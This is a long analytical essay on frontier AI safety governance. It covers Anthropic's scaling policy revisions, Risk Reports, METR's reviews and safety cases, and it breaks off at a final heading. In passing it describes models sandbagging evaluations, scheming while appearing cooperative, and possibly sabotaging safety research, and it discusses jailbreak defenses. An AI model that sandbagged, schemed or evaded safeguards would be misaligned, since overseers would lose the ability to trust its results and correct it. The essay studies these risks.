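Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the most detailed account of the following years. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, and led the rewrite published in February 2026. The post defends that rewrite, so Karnofsky has reason to dwell on the old version's faults, but he also credits the old version with some real achievements.

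Karnofsky hoped these policies would make companies work urgently on safeguards, because missing a public target would be embarrassing. He also hoped they would test practices that governments could later require and help people agree on what the risks were. A long voluntary pause was never a main goal.

The clearest success was in defending against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to help with something its developer has tried to block. Largely because of pressure from the policy, Anthropic's researchers built Constitutional Classifiers, which check whether people are using the model for help with weapons. People across the company also had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run and update them. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling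 access to Claude used the same protections.

Many of these people reported to different managers and had more pressing things to do. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some of them would have made the effort, and the defenses would have been weak. The practitioners who struggled to do fairness work at other companies often lacked the authority to involve anyone else. At Anthropic, the goal was public, and a Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

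How much this improved safety is less clear. Karnofsky is unsure whether the defenses were worth the effort. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A commenter on the post, who admits to having spent only about five hours on the question, estimates that about 10 hours of effort is enough to jailbreak almost any model, which would barely delay someone serious about building a biological weapon.

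Anthropic's later disclosures are better evidence. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic revealed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and it retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The policy got the classifiers built but evidently didn't ensure that someone would notice when they weren't working as intended.

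The results on security were mixed. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data could leave its systems. If a model's weights took up 2,000 gigabytes and a thief could move only 100 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 20 days, giving the company time to notice. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

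People at Anthropic also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should prevent theft even by a technically skilled employee with authorized access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which the company would probably have met without the data limits. Whether a team could meet the written standard therefore depended on how people interpreted it.

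### Targets nobody could reach

The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were much harder to meet. People generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection so quickly unless Anthropic stopped developing models, perhaps for years, or slowed down enough to have the same effect. The research organization RAND had called its own highest security level "currently not possible".

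Preparing for ASL-3 had felt urgent, but the goals for ASL-4 were vague, intimidating and impossible to meet, and they didn't make people work harder. Staff could pursue long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the deadline didn't arrive.

The policy also put pressure on the people judging the risks. If they declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky thought this could badly damage the company and do little for the public, and felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders can't easily check this, and people under such pressure may not notice how it affects them.

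Karnofsky also warns that when the people carrying out a safeguard think it makes no sense, they may put great effort into following its exact wording but not its spirit. The safety staff best able to improve things then spend their time on compliance, and colleagues start to resent safety work in general. The post presents this as a danger and doesn't document a case at Anthropic, but it resembles how NeurIPS authors completed their checklist by marking error bars as irrelevant to their experiments.

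Karnofsky concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A runner will finish a 5-kilometer race faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record. Strong jailbreak defenses were difficult but possible, so that target helped. The ASL-3 security target was either too easy or too hard, depending on how it was interpreted, and ASL-4 was out of reach. Karnofsky adds that a target has to be a good use of people's time, because a company can work hard on something that turns out not to matter much.

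This is a sensible account of how to motivate a company, but it rests on a few examples from one company, as one of the policy's designers saw them. The old safeguards were based on what would make a dangerous model safe, while an achievable target is based on what the company can do, so the company could meet it and still have an unsafe model. Karnofsky accepts this, and doesn't think either version of the policy could keep risks low while it remained voluntary.

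### How a report came to restrain its authors

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found the writing useful in itself. The team had to collect information from all over the company, and learned where the defenses were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most.

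The report then discouraged people from weakening safeguards just because they were inconvenient, which a model card seldom does. When someone proposed exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers worked, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to justify this in the next written update. People could still make the change if they had a good reason.

The difference was probably that the report described safeguards people were still using, so a later decision could make it untrue, and that Anthropic expected to publish an update. Researchers who wrote a broader impact statement, by contrast, could forget about it once the conference had accepted their paper. However, Karnofsky's account is our only evidence of how often the prospect of an update changed a decision. That prospect can't have helped with the classifier gap, since nobody knew there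 was anything to explain.

### Version 3

In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the industry should do. It promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. Security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

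Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, with one exception. It will delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and there is clear evidence that no rival will have one soon. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of two public documents the new policy mainly relies on, lists goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. The goals aren't firm commitments, but Anthropic says it will grade itself openly and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one completed goal. In February the company set out to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to look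 for them. It had "moderate confidence" that it would manage this by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared its findings with those from bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October 6.

This is a good target because outside attackers provide a standard that Anthropic didn't invent, but the company still designed the comparison and judged the result. Finishing almost three months early could mean that the goal was too easy, or that AI had made the work faster than expected.

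The second document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, including any that do large-scale research without supervision. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, and it explains why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It must also disclose noteworthy cases where its practices differed from those described in the previous report. This formalizes what had happened informally with the ASL-3 report.

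The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must approve it too. At least 200 employees see a version without redactions, so many people inside the company could recognize a misleading public version.

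The policy requires outside review of a report if it covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and its redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review of all or part of any report, though Anthropic may keep that review private. In other cases, Anthropic only aims to get outside review. Karnofsky considers outside review important but untested. He says a reviewer could damage the company with an unfair verdict based on secret information, which Anthropic couldn't easily rebut in public. Experts with no friends or donors at the company are also hard to find. Karnofsky would have liked the requirement to begin somewhat earlier, and says it doesn't partly because of a lack of time.

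Anthropic kept changing the policy after February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the dates that reports cover, redactions, review, and the thresholds for automated AI research and new kinds of weapons. In version 3.0, a model reached the research threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the threshold would be reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice its previous fastest sustained rate, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research.

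Progress in AI compounds, so doubling the rate is a bigger change than it sounds. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

Year at double the rate: 9² = 81 times

### Broken promises and self-grading

The most bitter objection is that Anthropic broke its word. The commenter who doubted the jailbreak defenses recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't withstand state-backed hackers. The commenter, an amateur in computer security, thought this standard was obviously impossible to meet, but says employees dismissed the warning and told people to trust the company's experts.

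Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and contained an escape clause, but admits that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment. The admission is important because people act on what they believe a safety promise means. Anyone who joined Anthropic, or argued against regulating it, because they thought it would stop was relying on a commitment the company now says it never quite made.

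Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They feared that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a promise to pause would attract much more attention than acknowledging the danger in a report and releasing the model anyway. They became more favorable after looking more closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and thought it more honest to drop the promise than to keep it and then use the escape clause. They also considered reports on unreleased models a real gain, because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it.

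Williams and Freund still have two serious worries. The first is that Anthropic chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The second is that the many other developers who modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's might copy its weaker commitments without its reports. Williams and Freund would have liked Anthropic to commit to more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for Roadmap goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

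Karnofsky thinks outsiders will compare companies' reports and put pressure on anyone who publishes a poor one. That works only if the reports contain bad news and someone reads them. The August report contained bad news, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, read it. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the idea but admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong, because Anthropic revealed "a lot of new information, some of it rather alarming", that it didn't have to disclose. A company that merely wanted to look safe would hardly have volunteered the classifier gap, though we can't tell from this what Anthropic left out.

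### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

METR's reviews are a better test, because its staff could see material that the public couldn't. METR (2026) first reviewed the section of the February report on AI automating research, and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, although METR's earlier research had found that respondents to such surveys are often poorly calibrated. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and wrote a second review that accounted for the planned changes.

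In its August report, Anthropic again rated this risk as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

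In the policy's example, 1.97 times the normal rate would produce about 76 times as much progress in a year, compared with 81 times at the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to distinguish the two. The public statement accurately described the central estimate, but it left readers thinking that the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own analysis suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

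Version 3 was supposed to prevent this. Karnofsky had argued that Anthropic could be more honest about risk once a bad finding no longer forced it to pause. The private report seems to have been fairly candid, so the problem may have been what the company chose to publish rather than how it judged the risk. If so, removing the pause helped with only part of the problem, because a company can have commercial reasons to sound reassuring even when crossing a threshold has few consequences under its policy.

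METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It concluded that the rate of improvement was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a common benchmark index, the multiple was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

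Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the main conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. The terms were worse for October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal report and which Anthropic could veto. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish isn't fully independent.

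Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Soon afterward, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the company appeared to have crossed it already. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole.

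This somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument, because a company facing an automatic pause would have been much more reluctant to make that announcement. But Anthropic had other reasons to be frank, since METR had published its estimate five days earlier and a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. The announcement also doesn't clearly make outside review compulsory. Unless the Trust asks for a review, the rule applies only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had chosen to allow METR's work, which corrected the public picture in August's report.

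### The six-week delay

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because it had decided the next generation needed better alignment and security than were then in place. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

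This pause closely resembles what the 2023 policy promised, which was to wait until the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic paused nine months after dropping that promise, so a binding commitment evidently isn't necessary for a pause. The company held back when it thought this would be useful, rather than when an old threshold required it, which supports Karnofsky's position. But outsiders can't rely on Anthropic choosing to pause, and the company decided for itself how long to wait. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

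The delay may not achieve much by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic will presumably start the training run with better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. However, the forecast covers only lost time, and even a short delay could be worthwhile if it improves security and alignment, which was Anthropic's main purpose. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also notes that the company is moving a significant number of researchers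 from capabilities to safety work, which could matter more than the delay itself.

Amodei announced another experiment that may be easier to keep up. Anthropic will wait 14 days after each new frontier model is ready before using it for research on making AI more capable. This recognizes that a model can need checking before its public release, because the company's own researchers may already be relying on it to build the next one. Suppose a new model arrives every 13 weeks and makes research 10% faster than the previous one did. Waiting two weeks each time would cost:

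2/13 × 10% ≈ 1.5% of the research

A two-week delay is modest given the chance to find a serious fault before the model has influenced its successor. It would give Anthropic time to run its own tests and watch how the model behaves in less sensitive work, but METR needed eleven weeks for its investigation.

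## Safety cases for frontier models

Anthropic's 14-day wait gives it time to look for faults in a new model, but someone still has to decide whether the results show the model is safe enough. In a safety case, the developer sets out the reasoning behind that decision, breaking the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and British law later required them for railways and offshore oil platforms. Interest in using them for frontier AI grew quickly from 2024.

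### A small safety case

Suppose a research team wants to leave an AI agent running experiments overnight on computers it shares with other teams. Its safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the agent won't destroy another team's work.
- Sub-claim 1: the agent can't change or delete other teams' files. As evidence, the team gives the permission settings and the results of a test in which it told the agent to delete a dummy file. Every attempt failed.
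- Sub-claim 2: the agent can't stop other teams' jobs. The team tested this in the same way.
- Doubt: the agent might find a password that someone left in a shared folder. The team searches the folders and removes any passwords it finds.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) identifies four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For an AI agent, the scope is that particular agent, with specified permissions, on specified computers. If someone gives the agent administrator access to fix a broken driver, the case no longer applies.

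Both sub-claims could be true and the main claim still false. If the agent fills the shared disk, other teams' jobs will crash when they try to save their results, even though the agent touched only its own files and jobs. The team must also argue that its list of sub-claims is complete, which no single test can establish. A model card or test scores don't require that argument.

### Arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks

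Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show what a case for a frontier model might look like. Their template argues that a model lacks the ability to assist serious cyberattacks, even without safeguards. The argument runs as follows:

1. Divide the risk. An attack is either of a known kind or a new one. The developer tests whether the model can help with known kinds. For new ones, it promises to watch for them after release, revise the case if necessary and take the model offline quickly in an emergency.
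2. Choose scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone without expert skills looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer starts with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
3. Choose test tasks. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. To pass, the model must not raise a non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice.
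4. Run the tests. The model can work alone or with hints from an evaluator, or the developer can see how well people do with the model's help.
5. Argue that a low score means low ability. The evaluators must show that they tried hard to get good results, for example by giving the model tools and extra training. They must also rule out sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly.

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model is bad at. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of scenarios may omit them. A hostile state could train the model on its private collection of software flaws, and other users might find better ways to use the model without telling anyone. A new kind of attack could do damage before the developer notices, and nobody can recall a model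 whose weights are already public.

The developer can reduce several of these doubts by setting a cautious pass mark and letting outsiders choose some of the tasks. A harder defeater to deal with is that a company has strong reasons not to take a profitable model offline, and no test of the model can show whether its executives would do it. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but a developer needs to reassess this for a newer model.

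A safety case based on a model's lack of dangerous capabilities fails most simply when the model improves. Anthropic had roughly reached this point for biological weapons when it activated ASL-3. Once a model is too capable for this argument, its developer has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

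### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft refueled in mid-air on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received a fire warning, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The aircraft soon exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and caught fire on a hot pipe. Design changes had introduced this danger decades earlier.

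The Nimrod had a safety case, which regulations made compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official inquiry as saying that the safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ended in March 2005, about 18 months before the accident.

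Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the process failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but gave the impression at handover meetings that it had finished the job. One of these hazards was H73, the risk of a fire from the pipe that later ignited the fuel. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports, and the ministry's team didn't read them carefully. The team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

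On paper, the ministry had therefore fully adopted the process, since it had the required document and an outside adviser had signed it. But nobody had properly worked out whether fuel could reach the pipe and what would happen if it did. An auditor who checked only that the hazard had an entry and a rating would have found both. The claim that better paperwork would have prevented the accident is convincing. Such claims often rely on hindsight, but in this case the fatal hazard was already on the list.

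The people involved mostly assumed that the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that very few people at its home base knew the safety case existed. The crews and mechanics who knew most about fuel leaks had no part in writing it. The earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London heard similar complaints about safety cases that consultants wrote to satisfy a regulator.

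Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable". He recommended keeping them but making them shorter and having the people who operate and maintain the aircraft help write them. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would look for risks instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later considered and rejected risk cases.

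### Greenblatt's case against expecting high assurance

In January 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave companies less than a 20% chance of writing convincing high-assurance safety cases if, within four years, they built AI that outperformed top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Such a case would have to be thorough enough for outsiders to audit and show that the total chance of the company's AI causing an existential catastrophe was perhaps below 0.25%.

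His first premise is technical difficulty. The company would have to protect its models from the most determined hacking operations of the most capable states. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing cooperative. Greenblatt thought there was about a 15% chance that the evidence would look very favorable, and even then he might put the probability of scheming at 3%:

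3% ÷ 0.25% = 12

The company would still need another argument that reduced the risk about twelvefold, such as evidence that its safeguards would stop a scheming model. He thought there was a 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction at a cost it could bear.

The second premise is that such strict security would greatly slow the company's researchers. The third is that a company that stopped for years to finish its safety case could no longer compete, and one that thought itself more responsible than its rivals would probably conclude that stopping did more harm than good. Greenblatt largely agreed with that reasoning, so he expected companies to go ahead without a high-assurance case.

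AI could do some of the missing work. Greenblatt imagined an optimistic scenario in which AI made research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. That would add 11 extra years of progress (2 + 9), or roughly six after losing half to delays and other difficulties. But most of the gain would come from the more powerful AI, and the company would first need a good argument that this AI wasn't sabotaging its safety research.

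Later events mostly support the competition premise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped most of its promise to pause. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), a spokeswoman said policy had shifted toward "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is consistent with Greenblatt's argument, which was about pauses lasting years. He had expected companies to delay a little for safety. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also makes his four-year condition more plausible.

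The evidence on security is more mixed. Karnofsky was as pessimistic as Greenblatt about stopping state-backed attackers in time. But Claude's proofs about software libraries show that AI can now take over some slow, expert security work, which weakens the premise about cost. These proofs don't protect against an employee who steals a model, and they offer little help with scheming, since nobody knows how to write "this model isn't scheming" as a property to prove.

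The feasibility of a safety case also depends heavily on the 0.25% limit. Greenblatt accepted that a case for keeping the risk below 5% would be more feasible, though he thought it would still require the strictest security. He preferred ordinary risk analysis because, when a company will release a model regardless of what a test shows, the test is useful only if it helps the company choose better safeguards or gives others clear evidence of danger.

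### The case for writing one anyway

Buhl and colleagues see benefits even in imperfect safety cases. A frontier safety framework sets out which tests a company should run, but a company writing a safety case must also explain why passing them makes a particular model safe enough. Writing down this reasoning can expose gaps, and it helps people work out what else is in doubt when one safeguard fails. Karnofsky's experience of writing Anthropic's ASL-3 report supports this.

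Safety cases can also suit regulators who don't know enough to write good rules. The regulator makes the developer show that its methods are adequate, instead of requiring a particular test that may soon be obsolete. But the regulator then has to judge a long technical argument, and may approve a bad one. Outsiders can check compliance with a specific rule much more easily.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Those opinions are weak evidence, since engineers' opinions of code review poorly matched what it caught. It is difficult to measure whether safety cases prevent accidents because the accidents are rare. It would be easier to give reviewers safety cases containing deliberate mistakes and count how many of the mistakes they find.

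Feakins and colleagues, who work on assurance and law at the University of York, support safety cases but think AI researchers have dropped much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design. They identify hazards, record what they did about each one and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. AI researchers have concentrated on testing the finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe partly because it didn't crash in tests and partly because many design decisions made a crash unlikely.

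Critics who say a safety case should start well before release are largely right. For example, a developer can try to keep information about weapons out of a model's training data, but only if it decides to do so before training. If it starts the safety case just before release, it can only test the trained model and add safeguards. A developer could begin the case when it plans a large training run, without doing a hazard analysis for every small experiment.

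Feakins and colleagues also criticize the cyber template for supporting a claim about new kinds of attack with a list of evidence but no argument connecting the two. A developer could have a monitoring system and an emergency plan that were both too slow. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap by adding deadlines, such as detecting every new kind of attack within a day and taking the model offline within a day once the safety case fails. These deadlines make the weakness obvious, because attackers sometimes exploit software flaws for long periods before anyone notices.

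In reply to Greenblatt, Feakins and colleagues argue that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. This answers the worry that a case is just a way to defend a decision, but not his point about competition, because a company can follow every step of the York method and still face a rival that skips them. Their example is only an illustration covering two hazards, so it can't show whether a fuller method would make frontier models safer.

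### Templates, probabilities and automatic drafting

A template reduces the work of organizing a safety case. A developer that starts from Goemans and colleagues' structure doesn't have to rediscover that evaluators may test a model too weakly, but it still has to decide which attackers and targets matter for its own model. If it also copies the scenarios, it is using the template in place of a hazard analysis. One check is to ask what the developer added or removed and why, because a case that leaves the template unchanged probably didn't get much thought.

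Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, deals with a different problem, which is how much confidence a finished argument deserves. Its users look for defeaters and can estimate the probability that each part of the argument holds. Barrett and colleagues applied it to a fragment of the cyber template with just seven parts. If all seven have to hold and are independent, being 95% confident in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each:

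0.993⁷ ≈ 95%

A full case would have many more parts. With 50 parts, each held with 99.3% confidence, confidence in the whole would be only 0.993⁵⁰, or about 70%. Separate arguments for the same claim can help. If a developer is 90% confident that its model can't assist an attack and, independently, 90% confident that its safeguards would block one, the chance that at least one protection holds is 99%. The two judgments are independent only if no single mistake would undermine both.

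Confidence of 99.3% that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day seems hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues also found the numbers hard to produce, but thought the attempt improved the case. Assurance 2.0 therefore prompts more thinking rather than saving work, unless a team treats the final percentage as a measurement.

To make the estimates easier to repeat, Barrett and colleagues replaced human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated probabilities, saw a summary of one another's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions about real events, their forecasts were better calibrated (closer to how often the events happened) than those of a human forecasting site.

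The panel then judged the eight defeaters in the cyber template. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and put scheming at 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but this shows only that the method is consistent, because fifty copies of one model can easily share a misconception even when they have different job titles. The seven scores are also too close together to help a developer much in deciding which defeater to address first.

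Software could also update a safety case from live measurements. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the case allows for a certain amount of further training and a year of improvements in how people use the model. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case. A program could track the training and mark the case as expired. It could also apply Assurance 2.0's rule that when one claim loses support, every claim that depends on it does too. This would reduce clerical work without replacing any of the thinking, but the program could detect only what someone chose to measure. A live safety case would presumably have missed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers too, unless it tested for that kind of gap.

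Having a language model draft the case is riskier. Language models can collect test results and keep references consistent, but a safety case depends on judgment, which was their weak point when they wrote model cards. A current model would write a much better draft, but it could also have produced Nimrod's documents in an afternoon without making the aircraft any less dangerous. A scheming model that wrote its own safety case would have a strong reason to make the argument persuasive.

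Language models seem more useful as critics. Barrett and colleagues recommend using them to search for defeaters, alongside people inside and outside the company whose job is to find flaws. They compare this to a trial, in which the defense and prosecution correct each other's bias. An outside review of one missile-defense system found a risk of accidental launch. A participant attributed the finding partly to the reviewers not expecting the system to be safe. QinetiQ's role with Nimrod shows that appointing a reviewer isn't enough. A company could ask each reviewer for their strongest objection and publish its answer, which would at least make it harder for a reviewer to sign off without reading the safety case.

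### What developers have published

By late 2026, no developer appears to have published a full safety case covering all the major risks of a frontier model. Google DeepMind has come closest in form, with a case arguing that a model lacks the ability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses the work of the case's outside reviewers. The case covers only scheming, and like the cyber template, it no longer holds once models have the ability it argues they lack.

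Safety frameworks are much more common than safety cases. Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025) proposed that companies use them to commit to writing safety cases at set points in development, and Anthropic's policy that year took a step in this direction. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), it called for an "affirmative case" that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

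Anthropic has since moved from fixed standards to Risk Reports, which are broader than DeepMind's case. The reports are close to what Haddon-Cave meant by a risk case, since Anthropic has to estimate the remaining danger instead of arguing that there is none. METR criticized the evidence on automated research, the kind of objection that Nimrod's independent adviser never raised.

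## Release testing and system cards under short schedules

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but frontier developers release models far more often. Most of what outsiders learn about a model comes from its system card, the report in which the developer describes its test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and OpenAI added appendices covering other products on September 22 and 29. It then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

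That is six publications in 75 days, or one every 15 days on average. Some covered only smaller models or updates. But if OpenAI had spent six months testing each one, as it did with GPT-4, it would have had about 12 releases in testing at any time.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer model that reasons at length before answering. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester calling this "reckless".

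The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also describes complaints about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised special tests for misuse, which can involve giving a model extra training on specialist data to see how dangerous someone could make it. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee considered this bad practice because the public would get a different version.

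OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can reasonably explain why testing takes less time, because much of the work on an early model goes into inventing the tests, and rerunning them on the next model is much quicker. But it doesn't justify leaving out the tests that involved extra training, which would have measured something the others didn't. OpenAI could have settled the argument about checkpoints by running the same tests on the earlier checkpoint and the released model and publishing the differences. The reporting doesn't establish whether the shorter testing missed anything dangerous.

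### Google's late model card

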